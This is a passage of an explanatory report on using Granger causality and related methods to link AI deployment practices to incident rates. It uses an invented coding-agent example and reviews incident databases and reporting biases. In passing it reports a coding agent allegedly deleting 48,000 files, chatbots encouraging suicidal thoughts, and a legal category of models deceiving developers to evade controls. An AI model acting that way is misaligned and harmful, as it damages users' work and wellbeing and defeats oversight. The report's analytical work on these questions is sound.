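# Granger causality and convergent cross mapping for AI usage and incident data: what temporal precedence can and cannot establish

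## What is being asked when we say a practice drives incidents?

Granger causality tests and convergent cross mapping are two statistical methods that look for cause and effect in measurements taken over time. The economist Clive Granger proposed his test in 1969. It checks whether the history of one quantity improves forecasts of another. Convergent cross mapping, which came later from ecology, checks whether an analyst can recover the values of a suspected cause from the history of its suspected effect. Both methods need only observational data, so researchers use them where experiments are impractical. Safety monitoring of AI systems looks like such a case, because companies keep changing how they release and run these systems, and often the only evidence of the consequences is a record of what changed and a record of what went wrong.

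In a typical case, a company loosens a control on an AI system, and some weeks later incidents increase. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm. Someone must then decide whether loosening the control caused the increase. If it did, the company should probably restore the control. If it did not, restoring the control will slow users down and leave the real cause in place.

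This report uses a running example with invented numbers. A company offers a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. The agent normally asks a person to approve each action, but users can switch the approval off. For 104 weeks the company records X, the share of sessions run without human approval, and Y, the number of incidents per million sessions. In week 60 it makes running without approval the default. X climbs from 30% to 50%, and from week 66 onwards Y is about 6, up from about 4. The incidents would include an agent deleting files that its user wanted to keep. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes such a case, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

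Anthropic announced a change of this kind in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several paid plans would by default no longer wait for a person to approve each action. Instead, an automated check reviews the actions and blocks those it classes as risky. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

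Anthropic reports that, among sessions its safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under its automated check. Users chose their own mode, and the sample includes only flagged sessions, so part of the gap may come from who chose which mode. The figures are still reason enough not to assume that less human approval means more harm, especially as users approved 97% of the prompts they saw. In the invented example, no automated check replaces human approval, but the direction of the effect still needs to be tested.

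### Precedence, forecasting and intervention

"The new default drove the rise in incidents" can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that a practice drives incidents may simply mean that X changed before Y did. This is temporal precedence, and it holds in the example because the default changed in week 60 and the incident rate moved in week 66.

Saying that a practice drives incidents can mean that knowing X, the use of the practice, improves forecasts of Y, the incident rate. This is true if past values of X and Y together predict next week's incident rate with smaller errors than past values of Y alone, which is what a Granger test examines.

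The claim can also mean that changing X would change Y. Suppose the company could hold X at either 30% or 50% for the same year and let everything else respond. The intervention claim is that the average of Y would differ between the two cases. Yuan and Shou use this sense of cause in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, where X causes Y if some outside perturbation of X can change Y. They point out that Granger's original work defined causality by how much the history of X matters for predicting Y. The word "causality" in the name of his test therefore suggests more than his definition covers.

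The forecasting claim is about weeks that happened, so we can settle it fairly directly with data. The intervention claim compares a week that happened with one that did not. In week 70 the company had X at 50%, and nobody can observe the same week with X at 30%. Any method that infers the intervention claim from records alone has to rely on assumptions about the unobserved week.

Drug safety offers an example of how one series could help predict another without causing it. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug-related adverse events?* describes Granger tests on monthly reports of side effects in FAERS, the database of the US Food and Drug Administration. The tests check whether earlier social media posts improve forecasts of those reports beyond what earlier reports give. A positive result could help a regulator spot problems sooner, but deleting the posts would not prevent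 any side effects, because the posts don't cause them.

Whether forecasting is enough depends on the decision. A good forecast is enough for a company deciding how many engineers to have on call next month, even if nobody knows why it works. But a company deciding whether to restore human approval needs the intervention claim. So do most decisions that rely on monitoring AI systems, such as whether to tighten a permission, withdraw a feature or require human review. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, which applies ideas from drug monitoring to AI systems, explains why the distinction matters in medicine. Reports of side effects show only a potential link to a drug. Finding out whether the drug was responsible can save a harmless product from withdrawal and turn attention to another drug that explains the event better.

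Precedence is necessary for causation because an effect cannot come before its cause, so timing can rule out a proposed cause. If Y had started climbing in week 55, the new default in week 60 could not have started the climb, though it might have made it worse. Even ruling out a cause requires the right dates. Incident records may give the date of the report instead of the date of the event, and users may change their habits when a company announces a change, before it takes effect. Anthropic published its announcement on 7 August, a week before the new default took effect.

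Coming first is not sufficient, because many things come first. In the weeks before week 66, the invented company might also have cut its price, signed up a large bank and added a tool for editing databases. Each of these would have preceded the rise, just as the new default did, so timing alone gives no reason to prefer one explanation over another.

Less obviously, X can also cause Y without improving forecasts of Y. An agent that deletes the wrong files does so within minutes, so the session and the incident fall in the same week. Last week's X then helps forecast this week's Y only to the extent that it resembles this week's X, and past values of Y may already contain that information. Yuan and Shou list infrequent sampling as one reason a Granger test can miss a real effect.

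### Counts, exposure and rates

Before anyone can ask what drives incidents, they have to settle what "incidents rose" means. A count is the number of incidents in a period. Exposure is the amount of use that gives harm a chance to occur, such as sessions, users or miles driven. The incident rate is the count divided by the exposure. Suppose a product causes 10 incidents in a month with 1 million sessions, and a year later 20 incidents in a month with 4 million sessions:

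- earlier month: 10 ÷ 1 million = 10 incidents per million sessions
- later month: 20 ÷ 4 million = 5 incidents per million sessions

Incidents have doubled, but the rate per session has halved. The product would look more dangerous on a chart of incident counts, even though the average session has become safer.

The same thing happens with real figures. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated how many conversations between US users and chatbots involved a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. All support-seeking conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of harm fell from roughly 60% to 33%. These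 estimates are rough because they rely largely on extending OpenAI's published figures to other companies' chatbots. Allowing for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put a weight of 59% on a falling rate with growing exposure and 10% on a rising rate, and assigned the remaining 32% to no classification. The count still matters when the rate falls, because about 1.6 million more conversations went badly in 2025 than in 2024.

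Mengesha and colleagues also name a third ingredient of any raw count, the propensity of people to notice and report an incident. As a formula:

recorded count = exposure × incident rate × share of incidents recorded

Dividing by exposure removes only one of the two nuisances. If journalists start paying attention to coding agents and the share of incidents recorded rises from a quarter to a half, the recorded rate doubles even though the agents haven't changed.

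The answer can also depend on the unit of exposure. Anthropic presents its automated check partly as a way to let the agent work longer without interruption. Suppose that in the invented company sessions average 20 actions with approval and 40 without it, and that every action carries the same risk of one incident in 10 million. There would then be 2 incidents per million sessions with approval and 4 per million without it. Running without approval doubles the risk per session but doesn't change the risk per action. Restoring approval would reduce incidents per session only because the agent would do half as much work in each one.

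### Measurements that depend on their own past

X and Y are each a time series, a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, here weekly. A lag is the number of time steps between an earlier value and a later one being compared with it, so the lag from week 60 to week 66 is six weeks.

Time series are awkward because each value depends on the ones before it. Users who switched off approval last week mostly still have it off this week, so the 104 values of X hold much less information than 104 separate experiments would. Yuan and Shou compare testing a single pair of series to examining one patient to find out whether diabetes and vision loss occur together.

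They also simulated pairs of unconnected island populations and measured how strongly each pair correlated. A common test for such a correlation shuffles the order of one series many times and checks how often the shuffled versions correlate as strongly as the real one. At the usual threshold, this test should give false positives for 5% of unconnected pairs, but it gave them for 30% to 92%, depending on how the populations changed over time. Shuffling destroys a series' dependence on its past, and that dependence had produced the strong correlations.

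A better procedure generates artificial series that keep the dependence on the past. The version that Yuan and Shou tried gave false alarms in 4% of cases when the populations were stationary and in 21% when they were not. A series is stationary if its average, its variability and its dependence on its past stay the same over time. Many methods need this property because they estimate a relationship from one stretch of data and apply it to another.

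Neither invented series would be stationary. X drifts upwards, so its average changes. The variability of Y, the number of incidents per million sessions, can change even when the true risk does not. Suppose the true risk stays at 4 incidents per million sessions, incidents strike independently, and weekly use grows from 1 million to 4 million sessions. In an early week the company expects 4 incidents, and chance typically moves that by the square root of 4, which is 2, so Y usually lands between 2 and 6. In a late week it expects 16 incidents, give or take 4, so Y usually lands between 3 and 5. The variability of Y has halved, so a week at 6 would be unremarkable early on but rather surprising near the end.

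Another possibility is a hidden common driver, an unmeasured cause that moves both series and so makes them look causally linked. Suppose the company also released a stronger model in week 58. Users trust it and stop asking for approval within days, whatever the default. Over the next two months they give it harder jobs on more important systems, and incidents rise. X moves before Y, and past values of X would even improve forecasts of Y, because X responds to the release sooner. Yet restoring approval might not reduce incidents at all, since the harder jobs would remain.

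The story is plausible. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while more experienced users give it more freedom and set more ambitious tasks. A user base that grows more experienced could therefore push up both X and Y.

*Graphical Causal Reasoning for Root Cause Analysis in Cloud Networks* (2026) applies Granger tests to failure events in computer networks, and it interprets the results causally only on the assumption that no hidden common causes affect the observations. Engineers who built a network at least have a diagram of what connects to what, but nobody has one for the users of a coding agent.

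### Has anyone run these tests on AI incidents?

Ten searches of arXiv, PubMed and the open web on 6 December 2026 found no published study that runs a Granger test or convergent cross mapping on AI usage and AI incident rates. The searches may have missed one, and a company could have done the analysis privately. But the gap is consistent with *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), which calls incident analysis "nascent" in AI safety and lists adapting forecasting methods from other safety-critical fields as an open problem.

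Several studies come close to testing whether AI usage drives incidents. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) tests whether AI usage Granger-causes changes in how much the complexity of people's writing varies, which is not an incident. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) does study harm, comparing the level and trend of reported malicious internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. This comparison relies on a single date, whereas a Granger test would need a time series of AI usage.

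Other researchers have modelled the incidents themselves. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) projects monthly incident counts to 2030, with a worst case above 2,500 a month. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) adjust for exposure, reporting delay and media attention, then look for shifts between phases of risk, such as rare occurrence or rapid expansion. This method can show when a rate changed, but not which deployment practice, if any, changed it.

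The nearest published comparison of usage with incidents comes from insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) develops an AI counterpart to road deaths per mile driven. It combines several public series into an index of incidents and another of usage, and finds that the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. In one pairing of series, publicly reported incidents roughly doubled while business spending on access to the leading models grew 25-fold. The paper treats the exercise as descriptive. Each index has only three yearly values, too few to support much more, compared with 104 weekly values for the invented company.

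## What data exist on AI use and AI incidents?

The invented company can count its own sessions and incidents every week, but outsiders usually can't. They have to take incidents from news databases, official crash reports or whatever a developer chooses to publish, then find a measure of use that covers the same systems and period.

### Sources of incident counts

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of alleged harms and near misses involving AI systems. Contributors submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event. By the end of July 2026, the numbering had reached Incident 1618. A small group supplies most of the reports. When Mengesha and colleagues checked in spring 2026, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions.

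The interests of editors and contributors therefore affect the counts. Atherton's 2025 roundup listed 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025, and the next listed 108 for November 2025 to January 2026. The numbering advanced by another 109 from February to April, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 148 new numbers for May to July. The jump to 148 may not reflect a surge in harm, because at least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo. Atherton had read about fake videos around an election there and then searched backwards through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

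The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, is much larger, with about 19,660 entries on 5 December 2026. OECD figures show about 18,935 entries around 10 November, so it grew by roughly 29 a day. Software collects news stories about AI, and language models sort them into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where harm plausibly could occur. Hazards made up 37% of the total when Mengesha and colleagues counted.

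A hazard need not involve any malfunction. A speech by the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warning of catastrophic AI risks became an entry on 5 December. The monitor also has two entries for 4 December about what appears to be the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. Late coverage adds more duplicates because the software attaches articles to an event for only four days, and anything published later is likely to become a separate event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD describes the monitor as tracking media discourse, and notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

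Researchers can't treat every database as an independent source. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AIID, so a trend that appears in both should count as a single piece of evidence.

Crash reports come closer to a complete count because companies must file them. California requires every company testing autonomous vehicles on public roads to report any collision within ten days and its total miles once a year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, collects crash reports nationally. Companies might still fail to report some crashes. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the latest version of the federal rules does little about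 under-reporting. No similar reporting system exists for chatbots or coding agents.

Developers hold the most useful records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public databases usually lack an agent's activity logs and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Logs could show whether human approval was turned on in the session where the files disappeared, which a news story may not mention. They would also show how many sessions had no problems.

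Internal records have gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in cloud services for generative AI, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. Some harms also happen outside the product, and a company that hosts a chatbot can't observe what a user does after closing the window. A developer's count also depends on its detectors, so a better detector can raise the count even if the system hasn't changed.

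### How a harm becomes an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public database as a series of filters. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system played a part, make a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six steps, 1 harm in 64 would enter the database. If people then got better at recognising AI's part in a harm, so that three-quarters of cases passed that step, recorded incidents would rise by half even if the number of harms stayed the same.

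Incident databases are more likely to record sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers who complain publicly. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country might never appear in them.

To separate harm from use, Mengesha and colleagues first specify the subjects, the type of exposure, the harmful events to count, and the time period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. They prefer a direct measurement from an authoritative source, but if there is none, they combine partial sources or ask experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, they don't give an estimate. Finally, they classify a risk as "mitigating" if exposure grows while harm per use falls, and "escalating" if harm per use rises while exposure grows or holds steady.

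In their chatbot example, the raw count reflects changes in recording as well as in use. The number of AIID entries that matched their question about suicidal thoughts and self-harm rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Since a recorded count is exposure times harm per use times the share recorded, we can work out how much the share recorded would have had to change:

- matching entries: 12 ÷ 2 = 6
- exposure: 12 million ÷ 4 million = 3
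- harm per use: 33% ÷ 60% = about 0.56
- share recorded: 6 ÷ (3 × 0.56) = about 3.6

On these figures, the sixfold rise came entirely from more use and more recording. The calculation is only an illustration, because the counts are tiny and half of the 12 entries were safety tests or general stories instead of individual cases. In the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from 8 to 77, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories, only 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025. They use both databases only to set a lower bound on harm.

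The framework can correct a misleading total, but it can't show the order of events. It compares one period with another, so a spike that reverses within the year looks like steady change. It also can't answer some questions. When Mengesha and colleagues applied it to cyberattacks and to deepfake scams, which use AI-generated video or audio of real people, they couldn't classify either one.

### A news database checked against an official record

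Driverless cars offer a rare chance to check a news-based series against one based on mandatory reports. Abraham and colleagues took 75 driverless-car incidents from the AIID, covering the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025. Of those months, 57% had no incidents. Reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event, but the fitted delay curve implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports raises the average.

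Abraham and colleagues compared this series with the collision reports that companies must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In the period that both cover, the AIID has between 0 and 4 incidents a month and the DMV has up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Because journalists might be slow to report incidents, they also shifted one series against the other by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the AIID running two months behind the DMV, and no shift gave a statistically significant result.

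They also used each series to assign every month to a phase of risk, such as "rapid expansion". The two sets of labels agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

(15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The labels had to differ in the 46 months when the AIID series was in the phase "no evidenced occurrence", because the DMV series has collisions every month and so was never in that phase. The labels matched in only 13 of the other 39 months.

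Abraham and colleagues give the overlap as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but they report 85. The abstract of the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning repeats the kappa of 0.062 but gives no dates that would resolve the discrepancy. The correlations of 0.123 and 0.199 are not significant at the usual threshold with either count. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.23 with 74 independent months, or about 0.21 with 85.

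The weak correlation between the news-based AIID series and the official DMV series must come partly from their difference in scope, so it doesn't prove that journalists pick crashes at random. The AIID series includes incidents outside California and incidents with Tesla cars that a human was supervising, while the DMV series covers companies testing autonomous vehicles in California. Whatever the cause, an analyst who has only the AIID series can infer very little from it about movements in the DMV series.

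Abraham and colleagues also ran an algorithm that looks for dates when the average level of a series shifts. It found five in the DMV series, and only two of them, February 2021 and November 2024, also appeared in the AIID series. Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can do better by reading the reports themselves, and they identified the arrival and departure of major operators this way. However, they had already analysed the DMV series, so this was not a blind test.

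Incident reports and collision records diverged most clearly after the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations. One of its cars had reportedly struck a pedestrian in California in October 2023 and dragged them 20 feet. Cruise's collisions in the DMV record fell from between 6 and 8 a month to almost none, but the AIID series for driverless cars averaged 0.37 standard deviations higher over the six months after the suspension than over the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute this rise to a surge in media coverage.

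The rise in the news-based series comes from an analysis of 17 events and is well within the range of chance. It also covers every company, whereas the drop in the official record is for Cruise alone. So we can't conclude that the suspension caused the rise. But the news-based series didn't reflect one of the largest changes in deployment the industry had seen, and an analyst relying on it would have had no reason to think the suspension reduced collisions.

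### Event dates and report dates

A test of temporal precedence needs to know when things happened. The AIID gives each entry an incident date, but the order in which entries join the database can be quite different. For example:

- 17 April 2025: a shooting at Florida State University, whose planning ChatGPT allegedly aided
- August 2025: OpenAI releases a new model, GPT-5
- between May and July 2026: the shooting enters the AIID as Incident 1487

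The shooting happened about four months before GPT-5 arrived, but its entry was added at least nine months after. Atherton groups 11 of the new entries under chatbots and interpersonal, self-harm or violence risks, and at least eight of them have incident dates between June 2024 and July 2025. An analyst who used entry dates would place all eight after GPT-5. This would make such incidents appear to increase after its arrival, whereas Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of bad responses to users in crisis fell from about 60% to 20% when GPT-5 arrived.

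The same mistake would affect data on the coding agent. Suppose the invented company's agent deletes a customer's files in week 58, two weeks before the new default, and a newspaper reports it in week 63. In a series built from report dates, the deletion appears three weeks after the new default, which could then be mistaken for its cause.

Reporting delays can reverse a trend. Abraham and colleagues found that the expected number of driverless-car incidents rose by 44% about every 37 months when they counted by the date of the event, but trended downward when they counted by the date of the report.

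Using incident dates is clearly better, but some are missing or imprecise. Of the 122 entries from Incident 1471 to Incident 1592, three have no date. Another 14 fall on the first day of a month, where we would expect about four by chance, so some of these are probably placeholders for an unknown day. These problems have little effect on yearly totals, but they matter when testing for a lag of a few weeks.

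Incident counts for the most recent months are always incomplete because some incidents have yet to surface. Atherton notes that several incidents with AI agents in late July 2026 missed the cutoff for the roundup. Epidemiologists correct for this with nowcasting, which uses past delays to estimate how many cases are still missing and scales up the latest counts. Abraham and colleagues applied it to deepfake incidents and multiplied the newest month's count by as much as five. The correction assumes that future delays will resemble past ones. In the deepfake data, incidents before 2019 often took years to enter the record, while after 2021 the median delay was one day.

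### Measures of use

Public measures of use are patchier than the incident databases. Driverless cars again have the best series. For chatbots, the sources are scattered company announcements, commercial estimates of web traffic, and surveys. The table lists series that Abraham and colleagues or Mengesha and colleagues used or cited.

| Series | What it measures | Frequency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
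| California DMV mileage | Autonomous miles by companies testing in the state | Monthly figures, filed once a year | December 2020 to November 2024 (48 months) |
| Waymo announcements | Total driverless miles to date | Irregular | 100 million by July 2025, over 200 million by February 2026 |
| ChatGPT weekly users | People active in a given week, worldwide | Irregular | 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025, about 850 million in December 2025 |
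| Similarweb traffic shares | Each chatbot's share of visits to the main AI sites | Monthly | Applied to 2024 and 2025 |
| Rock Health survey | US adults who use chatbots for health information | Yearly | 2024 and 2025 |
| GitHub stars for eight deepfake tools | How many programmers have bookmarked the software | Monthly | March 2017 to September 2025 (103 months) |

Abraham and colleagues used the DMV mileage to calculate an incident rate for driverless cars. The AIID has 39 incidents for the 48 months with mileage data, when companies drove 23.4 million miles, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate drifted downwards, but the trend was not statistically significant. The rate also counts incidents from other states but miles only from California. The totals from Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, cover far more driving, about 14 million miles a month between the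 two announcements. But that figure is an average over seven months, so it can't show whether use rose before or after a particular change.

The ChatGPT figures have the same problem, though less obviously. Mengesha and colleagues needed the number of US chatbot users for every month of 2024 and 2025, so they filled the gaps between known figures with straight lines. They then assumed that 0.15% of users in any week discuss suicidal plans, a figure OpenAI published in October 2025, and that the quality of responses improved in August and again in October 2025. This method is reasonable for comparing two years, but the monthly series would be useless for a Granger test. The interpolated months contain no new measurements, so the test could only recover the straight lines and the assumed dates of improvement.

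A poor measure of use can also shift the date at which risk appears to rise. Recorded deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but after Abraham and colleagues adjusted for media attention and for GitHub stars, which they treat as a sign of how widely the tools are available, the increase began in March 2022. An event in mid-2022 would therefore come before the rise in the raw series but after it began in the adjusted one. Between February and September 2025 the database averaged 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, its highest level, yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had grown so much. Stars don't measure use directly, since people can star a program without using it, and most people who make deepfakes may never visit GitHub.

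Official business surveys typically ask whether a firm uses AI, so a firm counts the same whether it runs ten sessions a month or ten thousand. Token counts, which measure how much text models process, would capture the difference. But they also rise when agents take on longer tasks, as the coding agent may once approval is turned off, even if the number of users and sessions stays the same.

### Changes in measurement

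A structural break is a date when the process behind a series, or the way it is measured, changes. Some breaks come from real changes in the industry, but others can come from revised definitions or procedures and are easy to mistake for changes in harm.

In November 2024, the OECD monitor replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models for classifying news. According to the OECD, staff are reclassifying the older entries with the new method. That should eventually make the series consistent. Until they finish, a download can mix two definitions of an incident, and downloads from different months can give different figures for the same past year.

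US reporting rules for automated-driving crashes changed on 16 June 2025, when an amended federal order took effect. The previous version required companies to report every crash in which the automated driving system had been on in the 30 seconds before the crash. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that, for less serious crashes, the new version adds conditions such as expected property damage above $1,000. Minor crashes therefore dropped out of the data on that date, regardless of whether the number of actual crashes changed.

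The amendment also removed the requirement that each company involved report a crash even if another company had already done so, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). If ten crashes each involved a vehicle maker and a separate operator, the old rules would produce 20 reports and the new rules 10. An analyst who counted reports as crashes would wrongly conclude that crashes had halved. NHTSA publishes the data since the amendment in new files with different fields and keeps the older files in an archive, so building a longer series requires joining the two and allowing for the change.

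Survey wording can have a similar effect. Mengesha and colleagues cite two American surveys from late 2025. In one, 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information of any kind. In the other, 35% of adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools at least once a week for mental health support. The second figure is higher even though the question is much narrower, which the different age groups may partly explain. Combining the two figures into a single "health use" series would create a change that never happened, and rewording a question within one survey can do the same.

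Gradual changes are harder to spot because they don't happen on a specific date. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, groups the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others decline. If the press shifts its attention from privacy to child safety, recorded privacy incidents can fall even if privacy hasn't improved.

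### What developers must report

New laws require some AI developers to report incidents, and these reports could supply the missing data. But as of mid-2026, the laws covered only severe events and did not require anyone to publish the reports.

The EU's AI Act has the widest scope. It requires providers and deployers of systems it classes as high-risk to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a serious incident includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't count. For high-risk systems, the deadline is 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 10 days for a death and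 15 days otherwise. The reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

California's SB 53 applies to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Such incidents include theft of a model or loss of control over one that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, even if no one is injured, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no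 requirement in either state to make the reports public.

Little of this would help with the invented coding agent. Deleting a user's files probably isn't a serious incident under the EU's definition unless the damage is severe, and the agent might not count as a high-risk system. Such a deletion would also fall outside the California and New York definitions. The company could have thousands of these incidents a year, enough for a weekly series, without having to report any of them.

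## How does a Granger test work?

Granger's definition of causality asks for much more than his test can deliver. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had suggested calling one signal a cause of another if its past improves predictions of the other. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in *Clive William John Granger*, recount that Granger arrived at his own version after studying a paper by Wiener. In the notation of the running example, Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, defined X as a cause of Y if

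σ²(Y | U) < σ²(Y | U − X)

Here U is all the information in the universe up to the previous period, U − X is the same information without the history of X, and σ² is the variance of the errors of the best possible prediction. So X causes Y if removing the history of X from U makes the best possible prediction of Y worse.

The definition assumes that U includes everything, so no common driver can be hidden and make one series look like a cause of another. Suppose the stronger model released in week 58 raised both the share of sessions without approval and, through harder jobs, the incident rate. U would contain the release date and the difficulty of every job, so the history of X would add nothing and X would not count as a cause.

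Granger called this use of all available information "completely unreal". To make the definition testable, he replaced U with a specified set of series and considered only linear predictions of stationary series. He called the result "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set", and warned that omitting a relevant series could produce spurious causality. People who report that X "Granger-causes" Y rarely mention these qualifications.

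### Two regressions and an F-test

In the invented company, the set contains only X, the percentage of sessions run without human approval, and Y, the number of incidents per million sessions. The test compares two equations for Y. The restricted equation is an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past:

Yₜ = c + b₁Yₜ₋₁ + b₂Yₜ₋₂ + error

The unrestricted equation adds the past of X:

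Yₜ = c + b₁Yₜ₋₁ + b₂Yₜ₋₂ + a₁Xₜ₋₁ + a₂Xₜ₋₂ + error

The analyst estimates the coefficients a, b and c separately for each equation by minimizing the sum of squared errors. The analyst then tests whether the data justify rejecting the hypothesis that a₁ and a₂ are both zero, which would mean that the past of X adds nothing to the forecast.

These equations use two lags, but the analyst has to choose the number. With too few, the equation may miss a delayed effect or leave some of Y's dependence on its own past unexplained. With too many, it starts to fit noise. Analysts usually decide with an information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra coefficient. For n weeks, k coefficients and a residual sum of squares RSS (the sum of the squared errors), the two common choices are:

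- Akaike: n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + 2k
- Schwarz: n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + k × ln(n)

Lower Akaike and Schwarz scores are better. With about 100 weeks of data, adding one more lag of both series improves the Akaike score only if it reduces the residual sum of squares (RSS) by more than about 4%, and the Schwarz score only if the reduction is more than about 9%. The analyst should compare all the candidate numbers of lags over the same weeks, and shouldn't pick whichever one makes X look most important.

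Suppose the analyst settles on two lags. The first two of the 104 weeks have no complete history, which leaves 102. The restricted equation has an RSS of 120 and the unrestricted equation has an RSS of 108. Adding the past of X can never make the fit worse, so some improvement is guaranteed even if X is irrelevant. The F-test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. It divides the improvement per added coefficient by the error variance that remains:

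- improvement per added coefficient: (120 − 108) ÷ 2 = 6
- remaining error variance: 108 ÷ (102 − 5) = 1.11
- F = 6 ÷ 1.11 = about 5.4

The 5 is the number of coefficients in the unrestricted equation. If the past of X added nothing and the test's other assumptions held, F would exceed about 3.1 in 5% of samples and 5.4 in about 0.6%. The analyst therefore rejects the hypothesis and reports that X Granger-causes Y.

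A large F doesn't imply a large improvement, because F also grows with the number of weeks. A common measure of strength is the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances. Here it is ln(120 ÷ 108), or about 0.105, where zero would mean no improvement. The typical error in a week's forecast falls by 5%, from about 1.08 to 1.03 incidents per million sessions, which might make little difference to someone planning next week's support rota.

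### What the result licenses

The analyst can say that, over these 102 weeks, adding the past two values of X improved a linear prediction of Y based on Y's own past two values. The 0.6% is the probability of an improvement at least this large if X's past were useless for the prediction. It isn't the probability that X has no effect on Y, and its calculation assumes that both series are stationary, which neither is.

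F can be equally large whether a higher X predicts more incidents or fewer, so the analyst has to check the signs of a₁ and a₂ to tell which.

The test doesn't identify the delay either. Incidents rose six weeks after the default changed, but the unrestricted equation uses only the previous two weeks of X. X can still improve the forecasts because it stayed near 50%, so its two previous values were high in every week from week 66 onwards. Any other series that rose around week 60 and stayed high could also have improved the forecasts.

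The result doesn't show that restoring human approval would reduce incidents. In *Granger Causality*, Hendry (2017) distinguishes Granger's definition from the usual test, which adds lags of a variable and checks their significance, and argues that this test "certainly confuses correlations with causes". Failing to find Granger causality wouldn't rule out a causal link either, because an omitted influence or poor measurement of X can hide one. Hendry still considers the test important for building forecasting models and deciding which variables they can omit.

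Granger wanted a harder test than the one most people run. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) examined whether advertising drives consumption or the reverse, and argued for judging such questions by out-of-sample forecasts, which predict data not used to estimate the equations. Hendry and Teräsvirta write that Granger was disappointed that people applied his concept mainly within the sample.

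For the coding agent, the analyst could estimate both equations on the first 78 weeks and use them to forecast each of the last 26. This guards against overfitting, since useless lags tend to make such forecasts worse. The test would still be weak here because X barely moves in the last 26 weeks, so the other series that rose around week 60 could predict just as well as X.

Granger also had doubts about the name. In the 1970s, he and the economist Paul Newbold suggested that "temporally related" might be a better term, as quoted in Mises Wire's *Depends on what the word “cause” means*. In his Nobel lecture, Granger said that "many ridiculous papers appeared" after he published his definition. He had worked on the concept for decades by then, so he was criticizing how people had used it, not the concept itself.

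### More than one equation

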